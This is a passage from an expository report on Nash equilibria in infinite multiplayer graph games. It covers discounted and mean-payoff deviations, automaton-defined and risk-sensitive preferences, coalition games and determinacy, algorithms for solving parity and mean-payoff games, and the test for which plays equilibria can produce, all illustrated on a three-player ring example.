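|Disc(ρ) − Dₙ(ρ)| ≤ Mλⁿ, where M = W/(1 − λ).

Brice proves this bound and uses it to recognise, from a finite history, that a deviation is profitable. If the new play is ahead of the old one by more than 2Mλⁿ after n moves, no continuation of either play can put the old one ahead.

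Suppose, for example, that each edge of the ring has weight 3 for player 1, the edge from a to s and the loop at s have weight 1, and λ = 1/2. Under (s, c, a), player 1 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Circling forever gives 6, and circling k times before leaving gives 6 − 4/8ᵏ, which is 5.5 for k = 1 and about 5.94 for k = 2. A single departure is therefore profitable, although it added nothing under the mean-payoff, and each further departure adds less than the one before.

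Here M = 6. After three moves, the accumulated payoff is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 in the new play and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 in the old one. The difference of 3.5 exceeds 2 · 6/8 = 1.5, so the deviation is certain to be profitable.

Smaller gains take longer to show, and no fixed number of moves is enough for all of them. A total gain of g shows within n moves, where n is the smallest number for which 4Mλⁿ < g. With the same numbers, a gain of 0.001 shows within 15 moves. For the mean-payoff, no finite number of moves is enough to tell whether a deviation is profitable. After a million rounds of the ring, player 1 may still leave for s and end up with an average of 1.

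### Do endless deviations matter in practice?

Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016), in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria*, suggest that resistance to finitely many departures may be enough in system design. They imagine a supervisor who punishes each departure with a small fixed probability. A player who keeps departing forever will eventually be punished with probability 1. If the probability of punishment is 1% per departure, the chance of escaping it for 300 departures is about 5%. They compare this with the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, which temporarily denies suitable bandwidth to users who deviate.

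This is a reasonable way to justify weak equilibria, but the punishment has to be severe enough. In the mean-payoff version of the ring, player 1 departs once every three moves. If a fine of F follows each departure with probability 1%, it lowers player 1's long-run average by F/300. Lowering the average from 3 to 1 would therefore require a fine of 600, which is very large for a game where no payoff exceeds 3.

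Punishing this deviation would also be odd, since players 2 and 3 each get 3 instead of 2 when player 1 stays on the ring. The deviation requires no ingenuity either, because "always move to b" is as simple as "always move to s". The number of departures measures how far a player strays from the old strategy, but it is a poor measure of how hard the new one is to find or carry out. The ordinary definition, which allows infinitely many departures, therefore seems the better default.

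### Plays that a player cannot compare

So far, every player has ranked all plays by a number. Any two numbers can be compared, so "the deviation is not better" means the same as "the deviation is worse or equally good". The two conditions differ when a player has several goals and no rule for trading one off against another, because some plays may then be incomparable.

Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, consider players with a list of objectives and several ways of ranking the combinations that a play satisfies. Suppose that a player has three objectives, that play A satisfies only the first, and that play B satisfies the second and the third. Their rankings compare the two plays as follows:

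| Ranking | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Whether the play satisfies all the objectives | Equally good: both fail |
| Disjunction | Whether the play satisfies at least one | Equally good: both succeed |
| Counting | How many it satisfies | B is better, by two to one |
| Maximise | The highest number on the list that it satisfies | B is better, by three to one |
| Lexicographic | The first objective, then the second, and so on | A is better |
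| Subset | Whether one play satisfies everything the other does, and more | Incomparable |

Under the subset ranking, neither play is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Suppose a single player chooses between A and B at the first move, and no other plays are available. Both choices are equilibria if an equilibrium requires only that no deviation be better, but neither is if every deviation must be worse or equally good.

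Bouyer and colleagues adopt the stricter requirement, although they say that the other would also be meaningful. Under the stricter requirement, a deviation from an equilibrium satisfies only objectives that the original play also satisfies. An equilibrium for the subset ranking therefore remains an equilibrium for every ranking in which satisfying more objectives never makes a player worse off. This is useful to a designer who knows the players' goals but not their priorities.

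Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, prefer the weaker requirement because the stricter one leaves very simple games, such as the choice between A and B, without an equilibrium. Both requirements are sensible, but they fit different kinds of incomparability. The stricter one suits a player who has a preference that the model leaves out, since calling A stable is then risky, while the weaker one suits a player who has no reason to switch, since it would be strange to call A unstable. This report uses the weaker requirement and counts a deviation as profitable only if it gives a strictly better result.

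### Preferences given by automata

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin compare plays directly, without turning each one into a number. Each player has a *parity automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads two infinite plays x and y one pair of vertices at a time. Every state has a number, called its colour. The machine accepts the pair if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is even, which means that the player prefers y to x. Preferences of this kind are called *ω-automatic*.

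Consider a player with the reachability objective of visiting u. This player prefers y to x exactly when y visits u and x does not, and three states are enough to check this:

- The machine starts in a state of colour 1, which means that neither play has visited u yet.
- If y visits u first, the machine moves to a state of colour 2.
- As soon as x visits u, whether or not y has done so, the machine moves to another state of colour 1 and stays there.

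Let x be a s s s … and y be a b c u u u …. The machine reads the pairs (a, a), (s, b), (s, c) and then (s, u) repeatedly. It enters the state of colour 2 at the fourth pair and stays there because x never visits u. Colour 2 recurs forever, so the machine accepts and the player prefers y to x.

One can find profitable deviations in the same way. Fix a profile of finite-memory strategies, let x be its outcome, and let y range over the plays that player i can produce while the others keep their strategies. Player i has a profitable deviation exactly when player i's automaton accepts x paired with at least one such y. For (s, c, a), player 1 can produce the plays that circle some number of times before ending in s, and the play that circles forever. Player 1's automaton accepts only the pair with the play that circles forever.

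The method covers all the win-or-lose objectives introduced earlier and combinations of them, such as reaching one target quickly and then, among equally quick plays, visiting another infinitely often. It also covers discounted sums when λ has the form 1/n, such as 1/2 or 1/3, but not the mean-payoff in general. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower class of preferences, in which each player sorts the plays into finitely many categories and a list specifies which categories the player prefers to which others. The ring belongs to this class. Player 1, for example, has four categories, which are, from worst to best, u, s, t and endless circling.

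Neither framework requires the preferences to form a consistent ranking. In their 2026 paper on automata, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues point out that preferences based on several criteria can go round in a circle. Suppose a player chooses among systems A, B and C, and prefers whichever of two systems does better on most of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
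| Cost | A | B | C |
| Performance | B | C | A |
| Reliability | C | A | B |

System A beats B on cost and reliability, B beats C on cost and performance, and C beats A on performance and reliability. Whichever system the player chooses, they can deviate to a better one.

This freedom also allows an automaton that accepts (x, y) when y is at least as good as x, and so accepts every pair (x, x). If acceptance counts as a profitable deviation, then keeping the old strategy is "profitable", and no profile is an equilibrium. The remark that a deviation without departures cannot be profitable therefore assumes that no play is better than itself. Counting y as better than x only if the automaton accepts (x, y) and rejects (y, x) fixes the problem.

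### Comparing lotteries

If a player randomises, or chance decides some of the moves, a profile produces a probability distribution over plays instead of a single play. The usual approach is then to compare probabilities of winning in win-or-lose games, as Alluwaym and colleagues do, and expected payoffs (averages weighted by probability) in games with numerical payoffs.

An average ignores attitudes to risk. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, therefore study *risk-sensitive equilibria*, in which no player can improve their perceived reward by deviating. They begin with the *entropic risk measure*, which is common in finance. For a random payoff X and a risk parameter r other than 0, its usual form is

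(1/r) · ln E[e^(rX)],

where E stands for the expected value. A positive r gives extra weight to good results and describes an optimist, while a negative r gives extra weight to bad results and describes a pessimist. As r approaches 0, the measure approaches the expected payoff. Brice and colleagues also introduce an extreme version for the two limits, in which an optimist looks only at the best result that has positive probability and a pessimist only at the worst.

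In the ring, the choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose player 1 always moves to s and gets 1 for certain. At b, player 2 moves to t with probability 0.6 and to c with probability 0.4, and player 3 sends the token from c to u. If player 1 moves to b instead, player 1 gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

| How player 1 judges a lottery | Moving to s | Moving to b | Is the deviation profitable? |
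|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of getting at least 1 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Probability of getting at least 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Expected payoff | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Entropic measure, r = 1 | 1 | 1.58 | Yes |
| Entropic measure, r = −1 | 1 | 0.73 | No |
| Extreme optimist | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Extreme pessimist | 1 | 0 | No |

For r = −1, we get −ln(0.6 · e⁻² + 0.4 · e⁰) = −ln 0.481 ≈ 0.73. The two options are equally good when r = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41, so player 1 can be mildly pessimistic and still gain by deviating.

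## How are all the other players treated as one opponent?

Whether player i gains by leaving a play depends on how the other players move afterwards. The most they can do to deter player i is push player i's payoff as low as possible from then on. To find how low that is, we replace them all with a single opponent.

### The coalition game

The *coalition game* for player i is a two-player game on the same arena. Player i keeps the vertices in Vᵢ and still tries to maximise fᵢ. The *coalition*, written −i, owns all the other vertices and tries to minimise fᵢ. Brihaye and colleagues point out that changing the other players' own payoffs would not change this game. Brice describes the same worst-case model for a system in an unpredictable environment, and here the other players take the place of the environment.

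There is one such game per player, so the ring has three. In player 1's coalition game, player 1 chooses at a and the coalition chooses at b and c. If player 1 moves from a to s, the payoff is 1. If player 1 moves to b, the coalition can take the token to c and then to u, where player 1 gets 0. The best payoff that player 1 can secure from a is therefore 1. This number is the *value* of a for player 1, written val₁(a). The values for all three players are:

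| | a | b | c | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| val₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| val₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| val₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For example, val₂(a) is 1 because the coalition moves to b rather than s, where player 2 would get 2. Player 2's best move is then to t, since the coalition would answer a move to c by moving to u. The value val₃(a) is 0 because the coalition can take the token through b to t before player 3 has a turn.

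To hold player 1 to 0 from b, player 2 has to move to c and player 3 has to move to u. But player 2 gets 0 at u and would get 1 at t. If player 2 followed their own interest at b, knowing that player 3 would move to u, the token would go to t and player 1 would get 2. So val₁(b) = 0 is the payoff the others could hold player 1 to, though it would be a poor prediction of what they want to do. It is still the relevant value for a Nash equilibrium, because the others need not want to carry out their threats.

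The values do not predict how player 1 will play either. Suppose each player uses the safest move in their own coalition game, which is s for player 1, t for player 2 and u for player 3. The profile (s, t, u) is not an equilibrium, because player 1's safe move guards against a move to c that player 2 does not make.

In the two-player cost game of Brihaye and colleagues, where player 1 wants to reach C and player 2 wants a low average cost, the coalition against player 2 is just player 1. As an opponent, player 1 no longer cares about reaching C and only wants to make player 2's average as high as possible. The way to do this is to take the expensive detour through D at every visit to A. If player 2 keeps returning to A, the token repeats the cycle A D B, which costs 2 + 3 + 1 over three moves, an average of 2. If player 2 goes to C instead, the cycle B C costs 1 + 3 over two moves, which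 is also an average of 2. The value is therefore 2, although player 2 would pay only 1 if player 1 moved straight to B. (Brihaye and colleagues list only the move to C as optimal for player 2, but with these weights the two moves are equally good.)

### Splitting the opponent into separate players

A single opponent might seem stronger than several separate players, because it can plan for all their vertices at once. In the games described so far, it has no such advantage. A coalition strategy τ gives a move after every history that ends outside Vᵢ, and each of these histories ends at a vertex that belongs to exactly one other player. We can therefore give each player j in the coalition their own part of τ:

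σⱼ(h) = τ(h) for every history h that ends in Vⱼ.

These parts do not overlap, and together they make up τ. Conversely, any strategies chosen by the players in the coalition combine into one coalition strategy. Against any given strategy of player i, the combined strategy and the separate ones produce the same play.

The players in the coalition can coordinate without messages because each of them sees every move. Suppose the coalition plans to let player 1 circle twice, and to send the token to u on the third visit to c. Player 3 can count the visits without help. If τ is a finite-memory strategy, each player in the coalition runs a copy of its machine. All the copies read the same vertices, so they are always in the same state.

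The players must know τ before play begins, but this adds no requirement for an equilibrium, since the strategy profile already specifies their moves after a deviation.

The same splitting works for a coalition that makes a fresh random choice at each vertex, because the owner of the vertex can make that choice alone. The splitting can fail if players move simultaneously or do not see the whole history.

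### Two ways to define the value

So far, "the best payoff that player i can secure" has been an informal phrase. There are two natural ways to make it exact, and they differ in who has to commit to a strategy first. Let play start at v. The *lower value* is

sup over σᵢ of [ inf over σ₋ᵢ of fᵢ(⟨σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩) ],

and the *upper value* is

inf over σ₋ᵢ of [ sup over σᵢ of fᵢ(⟨σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩) ].

Here "sup" and "inf" mean the maximum and the minimum, except that strategies may only get arbitrarily close to these values without reaching them. In the lower value, player i commits to a strategy first, and the coalition picks the most damaging reply. In the upper value, the coalition commits first, and player i picks the best reply. Knowing the other side's strategy never hurts, so the lower value is at most the upper value. The game is *determined* if the two values are equal from every vertex v, and valᵢ(v)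 is then their common value.

Equilibria involve both the upper and the lower value. A profile fixes the others' strategies, and player i may choose a deviation knowing them, so no threat can hold player i's payoff below the upper value. The lower value is the payoff player i can guarantee without knowing the others' strategies. Any gap between the two values would contain payoffs that player i could not guarantee but that no single threat could prevent. A determined game has no gap, so the test for equilibrium plays in the next section can use one number for both purposes.

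Matching pennies has such a gap if neither player randomises. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match gets 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. This player gets 0 when committing first, because the other then chooses the opposite side, and 1 when the other commits first. The two players choose at the same time, so neither order describes the game better. When players take turns, each player sees the earlier choices before choosing. In a turn-based game of finite length, working back from the end shows that the two values agree.

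### Borel determinacy

An infinite game has no last move from which to reason backward, and it may not be determined even if the players take turns. In 1953, David Gale and Frank Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct a turn-based win-or-lose game in which neither side has a winning strategy. The construction goes through all the strategies of both sides and, for each one, picks a play on which it fails. The resulting objective has no usable description, so engineers would not use it as a specification.

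Donald Martin's *Borel determinacy* (1975) shows that such trouble cannot arise with any of the objectives in this report. Suppose two players take turns and see every move. If the set of plays that one of them wins is a *Borel set*, one of the two has a winning strategy. The Borel sets are those that can be built from sets of the form "all plays that begin with the history h" by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

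A reachability objective is a Borel set because it is a union of countably many such starting sets, one for each history that ends in the target. For a Büchi objective, the token must visit U at some point after each move. The condition for each move is again a union of starting sets, so the objective is a countable intersection of these unions, which can be expressed using complements and countable unions. Parity and Muller objectives are combinations of finitely many Büchi objectives and their complements.

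The theorem covers games that are won or lost, but thresholds extend it to numerical payoffs. For a number r, let player i win the play ρ if fᵢ(ρ) ≥ r. For the payoffs in this report, the set of plays that player i wins is Borel, so one side has a winning strategy in this threshold game. The game gets harder for player i as r increases, so there is a point below which player i has a strategy that guarantees r and above which the coalition has a strategy that keeps the payoff under r. The lower and upper values therefore both equal that point. From a in the ring, player 1 wins the threshold game for every r up to 1 and loses it for every larger r.

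The theorem does not show which side wins or bound the memory that a winning strategy needs. Separate theorems give stronger conclusions for the common objectives and payoffs.

### Values and optimal strategies

A strategy for player i is *optimal* from v if it guarantees at least valᵢ(v), and a coalition strategy is optimal from v if it keeps player i's payoff to at most valᵢ(v). A determined game may lack optimal strategies. In an example from Brihaye and colleagues, a single player starts at A and can stay there or move to B for good. The cost is 1/n if the player visits A n times before moving to B, and infinite if the player stays at A forever. The player can get the cost below any positive number, so the value is 0, but every strategy has a cost greater than 0.

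The coalition may also have no optimal strategy. Suppose it controls both vertices, and player i gets 1/n if the token leaves A after n visits and 1 if it never leaves. The coalition can hold player i to 0.01 or 0.0001, but no strategy holds player i to 0.

If a game has only finitely many possible payoffs, both sides have optimal strategies from every vertex. Player i uses a winning strategy for the threshold valᵢ(v), and the coalition uses a strategy that keeps player i from reaching the next higher payoff. This covers the ring and all win-or-lose games with Borel objectives.

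Brihaye and colleagues call a game *coalition-determined* if, for every player i, the coalition game is determined and each side has a strategy that is optimal from every vertex. The game is *positionally* coalition-determined if these strategies can be positional. Four kinds of measure meet this stronger condition: the cost of reaching a target when the weights are non-negative, the discounted sum, the mean-payoff, and a ratio of two running totals, such as energy used per parcel delivered. For the ratio, every cycle must increase the second total. Different players may have different measures, since each coalition game involves only one player's payoff.

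The definition has a refinement for the mean-payoff, where the running average may never settle. It lets the coalition minimise a second function gᵢ instead of fᵢ, as long as gᵢ is at least as large as fᵢ on every play. (Brihaye and colleagues state this for costs, so their inequality runs the other way.) Strategies σᵢ* and σ₋ᵢ* are then optimal if, from every vertex v,

inf over σ₋ᵢ of fᵢ(⟨σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ⟩) = valᵢ(v) = sup over σᵢ of gᵢ(⟨σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*⟩).

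For the mean-payoff, fᵢ is the lim inf of the running average and gᵢ is the lim sup, the highest level to which the average keeps returning. In the earlier play with blocks of doubling length, fᵢ is 1/3 and gᵢ is 2/3. A coalition that keeps the lim sup at or below valᵢ(v) does the same for the lim inf, so the refinement requires more of the coalition than ordinary determinacy does.

The coalition can meet this demand because it has an optimal positional strategy. If we fix that strategy and delete the coalition's unused edges, every cycle that player i can still reach from v has an average of at most valᵢ(v). Otherwise, player i could repeat a better cycle forever and get more than valᵢ(v). Any long path consists of such cycles and fewer than |V| leftover moves, whose effect on the average fades as the path grows. So even the lim sup is at most valᵢ(v). The same argument with the sides exchanged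 shows that player i's optimal positional strategy keeps the lim inf at or above valᵢ(v).

### Solving reachability games

When one side wants the token to reach a set U, we can find the winner from every vertex by working backwards from U. Call this side the attacker and the other the defender. Let A₀ = U, and form Aₖ₊₁ by adding to Aₖ

- every vertex of the attacker that has at least one edge into Aₖ, and
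- every vertex of the defender whose edges all lead into Aₖ.

The sets can only grow, so they stop changing after at most |V| rounds. The final set is called the *attractor* of U. The attacker wins from any vertex in it by always moving to a vertex that joined in an earlier round. Outside it, every defender vertex has an edge that stays outside and no attacker vertex has an edge that leads in, so the defender can keep the token out forever. Both strategies are positional. An algorithm that counts, for each defender vertex, the edges that do not yet lead into the set processes each edge only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the arena.

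Two attractors are enough to compute all of player 1's values in the ring. Player 1 gets 0 only at u, so the first is the coalition's attractor to {u}. The first round adds c and the second adds b, but a stays out because player 1 can move from there to s. Hence val₁ is 0 only at b, c and u. The second attractor starts from {s, u}, because the coalition must bring the token to s or u to hold player 1 to at most 1. The rounds add c, then b, then a, whose two edges both lead into the set by then. Only t stays out, so val₁ is 1 at a and s, and 2 at t.

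For a Büchi objective, we repeat the computation. We first find the vertices from which player i cannot force a visit to U. The coalition wins from these, and from every vertex where it can force the token into them. We delete all of them and start again on what remains. When there is nothing more to delete, player i can force another visit to U from every remaining vertex, and so can force infinitely many.

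### Solving discounted games

With a discounted sum, the values satisfy one equation per vertex. At player i's vertices,

valᵢ(v) = the maximum, over the edges from v to v′, of w(v, v′) + λ · valᵢ(v′),

and at the coalition's vertices the same equation holds with the minimum. The equations have exactly one solution, and each side can play optimally by always choosing an edge that attains its maximum or minimum.

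To apply them to player 1 in the ring, let the ring edges have weight 3, as before. Let the edge into s and the loop at s have weight 1, the corresponding edges for t weight 2, and those for u weight 0. With λ = 1/2, the loops at s, t and u are worth 2, 4 and 0. At c the coalition moves to u, which gives player 1 nothing. At b, moving to t would give player 1 2 + 4/2 = 4 and moving to c gives 3 + 0 = 3, so the coalition moves to c. At a, player 1 gets 1 + 2/2 = 2 by moving to s and 3 + 3/2 = 4.5 by moving to b. Player 1 therefore prefers to stay on the ring and be punished, because the two early weights of 3 count for more than everything that comes later.

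With λ = 0.9, moving to s is worth 10 and moving to b only 5.7, so the punishment now deters player 1. The switch happens at λ = √(2/3), or about 0.816. For any larger λ, the optimal moves are s at a, c at b and u at c, as in the mean-payoff game. More generally, when the discount factor is close enough to 1, optimal strategies for the discounted game are also optimal for the mean-payoff game.

### The cost of solving mean-payoff and parity games

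One way to solve the equations is to guess the values, put them into the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most λ, so this can take a very long time when λ is close to 1. Zwick and Paterson used a similar iteration directly on mean-payoff games, and its running time grows with the size of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by a thousand could make it take a thousand times as long, even though the game is essentially the same.

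Computer scientists had good reason to expect a faster algorithm. A positional strategy is short to write down, and once one side has fixed its strategy, only the other side has choices left, so it is easy to check what that side can achieve. A proposed optimal strategy can therefore serve as a short proof that the value is at least, or at most, a given number. Problems with such proofs belong to the class NP ∩ coNP, and few natural problems in that class lack a known fast algorithm. *Lasso Games* (2026) notes that parity games also belong to this class, and describes an equivalent finite game that stops when the token first closes a cycle and compares the colours on that cycle.

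A quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games has existed since 2017. Quasipolynomial means the running time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential function. According to *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026), solving a parity game with 2k colours takes roughly n^(log k) steps per edge.

Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games appeared in the autumn of 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results found by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes such algorithms for both mean-payoff games and games with chance. At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (2026) proved a similar bound with a more general method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. They treat the value equations as a map from guesses to better guesses. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains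 the true values and repeatedly cuts an eighth off each side.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, November 2026) proves that mean-payoff games without chance can be solved in polynomial time. Its algorithm finds the exact values and optimal positional strategies for both sides, and the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the size of the weights. The algorithm first solves discounted games by keeping one positional strategy per side. Player i's strategy gives a lower bound on each value, and the coalition's strategy gives an upper bound. Each round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the bounds.

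In the ring with λ = 0.9, suppose player 1 starts with the move to s, and the coalition starts by moving from t to b and from u to c. The value of a then lies between 10 and 21. When the coalition changes its move from t to go to c instead of b, the upper bound falls to 10, so the value of a is 10.

The gap cannot keep halving forever, because there are only finitely many pairs of positional strategies. Lu and colleagues show that the possible gaps cluster around polynomially many orders of magnitude, which limits the number of rounds. They then choose a discount factor close enough to 1 to give optimal strategies for the mean-payoff game. If k of the vertices are random, the bound becomes N^O(2^k), where N measures the size of the arena. This is still polynomial for any fixed k. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based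 games with chance that does not require k to be fixed.

Parity games can also be solved in polynomial time, because a reduction from the 1990s turns them into mean-payoff games. Let n be the number of vertices, and give every edge that leaves a vertex of colour p the weight (−n)^p. Even colours then have positive weights and odd colours negative ones, and a single vertex of the largest colour on a simple cycle outweighs all the smaller colours together. Player i wins the parity game from exactly those vertices where the mean-payoff value is positive. In the parity example from the first section, where a and b have colour 1 and c has colour 2, the weights on the ring are −6, −6 and 36. Their sum is positive, and the player wins if the token circles forever. The weights can be very large, but they have only polynomially many digits, and the operation count of Lu and colleagues does not depend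 on them.

The new algorithm outputs strategies as well as values, which matters because the strategies in a mean-payoff game can't be read off from the values, as they can in a discounted game. Suppose player i owns a vertex x with a loop of weight 0 and an edge to a vertex y, whose only outgoing edge is a loop of weight 1. Both vertices have value 1, but if player i loops at x forever, the token stays on a vertex of value 1 and the payoff is 0. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that, in general, finding the strategies when the values are known is as hard as solving the game from scratch.

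Some objectives remain much harder. A *Streett objective* is a list of conditions of the form "if the token visits R infinitely often, it also visits G infinitely often", which can describe the requirements on a server that must answer several kinds of request. An *Emerson–Lei objective* is any combination of conditions of the form "the token visits S infinitely often", built with "and", "or" and "not".

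| Player i's objective or payoff | Cost of solving the coalition game |
|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | Linear time |
| Büchi, co-Büchi | Polynomial time, with repeated attractors |
| Discounted sum, mean-payoff | Polynomial time |
| Parity | Polynomial time, through mean-payoff games |
| Streett | coNP-complete |
| Emerson–Lei | PSPACE-complete |

For the last two entries, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP or P = PSPACE, respectively, and few computer scientists expect either to hold. Each player has a separate coalition game, so one player's complicated objective does not make the other players' values harder to compute.

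## Which plays can a Nash equilibrium produce?

In the example game, the profiles (s, c, u) and (s, t, u) produce the same play, a s s s …, but only (s, c, u) is an equilibrium. So a play can be an equilibrium outcome even if one of the profiles that produce it is not an equilibrium. To rule a play out, we would in principle have to check infinitely many plans for histories off the play. The coalition games make this search unnecessary. If any threat can keep player i on the play, the harshest threat can, and the values of these games measure how harsh that threat is.

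### The test

Suppose that the payoffs are prefix-independent and that the coalition has an optimal strategy against each player. Then a play ρ is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if and only if

fᵢ(ρ) ≥ valᵢ(ρₙ) for every player i and every n such that ρₙ belongs to player i.

In other words, whenever the token is at one of player i's vertices, the play must give player i at least as much as player i could secure from there against all the others. Brice calls this result "folklore", and the literature has versions of it for many classes of games.

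For each player, the left-hand side is the same number throughout the play, so only the highest value matters. Although the play is infinite, the arena has finitely many vertices, so there are only finitely many inequalities to check.

Also checking the vertices that player i does not own makes no difference. The coalition moves at those vertices, and none of its moves can lower valᵢ, because the value there is already the lowest among the possible next vertices. So if valᵢ exceeds fᵢ(ρ) at such a vertex, it still exceeds fᵢ(ρ) when the token next reaches a vertex of player i, and the play fails the check there. If the token never reaches another vertex of player i, the coalition could produce the rest of the play on its own, so valᵢ could not have exceeded fᵢ(ρ) at the earlier vertex.

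In a win-or-lose game, winners always pass the test, and a loser passes if the token never visits a vertex they control from which they could have forced a win. Suppose player 1 wins if the token ever leaves the ring. Player 1 can force this from a by moving to s, so no equilibrium produces the endless cycle.

### The example game

With the original payoffs, the values that matter on the ring are val₁(a) = 1, val₂(b) = 1 and val₃(c) = 1. The loops at s, t and u need no check, since nobody has a choice there. For plays that start at a, the test gives these results:

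| Play | Payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in s, after any number of rounds | 1, 2, 2 | Passes |
| a b t t t … | 2, 1, 0 | Passes |
| Ends in t after one or more full rounds | 2, 1, 0 | Fails: player 3 gets 0 but could secure 1 at c |
| Ends in u | 0, 0, 1 | Fails: player 1 gets 0 but could secure 1 at a |
| Circles forever | 3, 3, 3 | Passes |

The three positional equilibria produce only three plays. Infinitely many others pass the test, in which the token goes round the ring one or more times before player 1 leaves for s, but they give no new payoffs.

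Two plays can have the same payoffs even though a Nash equilibrium can produce only one of them. If player 2 moves to t on the first visit to b, player 3 never has a turn and gets 0. If the token visits c, player 3 can secure 1 from there, so no equilibrium whose play visits c can give player 3 less than 1.

The starting vertex also matters. If the game starts at c, the play c u u u … passes, because player 3 gets the 1 they can secure from c and the token never visits a or b. The profile (b, t, u) is an equilibrium that produces this play.

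The test also reduces finding an equilibrium to finding a path. To find an equilibrium with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, we delete every vertex whose owner could secure more than their target payoff from there. This removes c and u, where player 3 could secure 1. The only remaining path from a to t is a b t. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) builds a graph of this kind as part of an algorithm for mean-payoff games.

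### Why a play that fails cannot be an outcome

Suppose an equilibrium σ produces ρ, but fᵢ(ρ) < valᵢ(ρₙ) at some vertex ρₙ of player i. By the definition of the value, player i has a strategy τ that guarantees more than fᵢ(ρ) from ρₙ, whatever the others do.

Player i can then deviate by following σᵢ until the history is ρ₀…ρₙ and switching to τ from there. The others keep their strategies, so the token still reaches ρₙ. From then on, their strategies together form one strategy of the coalition, and τ guarantees player i more than fᵢ(ρ) against every coalition strategy. The payoff is prefix-independent, so the moves before ρₙ do not affect it. The deviation is therefore profitable, which contradicts the assumption that σ is an equilibrium.

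For example, if a profile produces a b c a b t t t …, player 3 can get 1 instead of 0 by moving to u on the first visit to c. This works whatever players 1 and 2 have planned.

The test does not depend on determinacy, because the upper value is always a correct threshold. This matters when players move simultaneously without randomising, since the upper and lower values can then differ. Ummels and Wojtczak set the threshold at the lowest payoff that the coalition can force on a player with non-random strategies. They prove that positional strategies are enough to do this in mean-payoff games.

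### Why a play that passes is an outcome

Now suppose that ρ passes. We construct an equilibrium in which every player follows ρ, and if one player deviates, the others switch to an optimal coalition strategy against that player.

To do this, they have to know whom to punish. In their 2012 paper, Brihaye and colleagues define a function P that records who left the play first. For each history, P gives either the name of a player or "nobody":

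- At the start, P(ρ₀) = nobody.
- If P(h) = nobody and the next history hv still lies on ρ, then P(hv) = nobody.
- If P(h) = nobody and hv does not lie on ρ, then P(hv) is the owner of the last vertex of h.
- If P(h) is already a player, then P(hv) = P(h).

Every player sees every move, so each can work out P on their own. Once P is set to a player, it never changes, even if another player deviates later. This is harmless because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

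After a history h that ends at one of player j's vertices, player j chooses a move as follows:

- If P(h) = nobody, player j moves to the next vertex of ρ.
- If P(h) is another player i, player j plays their own part of the optimal coalition strategy against i, treating the vertex reached by i's departure as the start of a new game.
- If P(h) = j, player j may do anything.

Brihaye and colleagues have player j use an optimal strategy in the last case, while Brice leaves the choice open. The choice does not affect the result, because a player who deviates has replaced their strategy anyway.

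If nobody deviates, the outcome is ρ. Suppose that player i deviates and that the new play ρ′ differs from ρ. Let ρ₀…ρₙ be the first point of departure, so that ρₙ belongs to player i and the token moves to ρ′ₙ₊₁ instead of ρₙ₊₁. From then on, P names player i, and the others play the optimal coalition strategy against i. Hence

fᵢ(ρ′) ≤ valᵢ(ρ′ₙ₊₁) ≤ valᵢ(ρₙ) ≤ fᵢ(ρ).

The three inequalities hold for different reasons:

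1. The coalition holds player i to the value of the vertex where the punishment starts, and the earlier moves do not affect the payoff.
2. Player i can move from ρₙ to ρ′ₙ₊₁, so ρₙ is worth at least as much to player i as ρ′ₙ₊₁.
3. The play ρ passes the test at ρₙ.

Therefore, no deviation is profitable. This includes deviations with infinitely many departures, because the coalition's strategy works against everything player i might do after the first departure.

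### One deviation, step by step

Let ρ be the play a b c a b c a s s s …, in which the token goes round the ring twice before player 1 leaves for s. Player 1's payoff is 1. Suppose player 1 instead never leaves the ring, hoping to get 3. The coalition's optimal strategy against player 1 is to move from b to c and from c to u.

For the first six moves, player 1's new strategy agrees with the plan, so nobody can tell that anything has changed. The play then continues like this:

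| History so far | P | Who moves | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c a b c a | Nobody | Player 1 | To b, where the plan was s |
| a b c a b c a b | Player 1 | Player 2 | To c |
| a b c a b c a b c | Player 1 | Player 3 | To u |
| a b c a b c a b c u | Player 1 | Nobody has a choice | Stays at u |

Player 1 gets 0 instead of 1. From c, player 3 moved back to a on the first two visits and to u on the third, because by then P named player 1. Carrying out the threat gives player 2 0 and player 3 1, whereas the plan would have given each of them 2.

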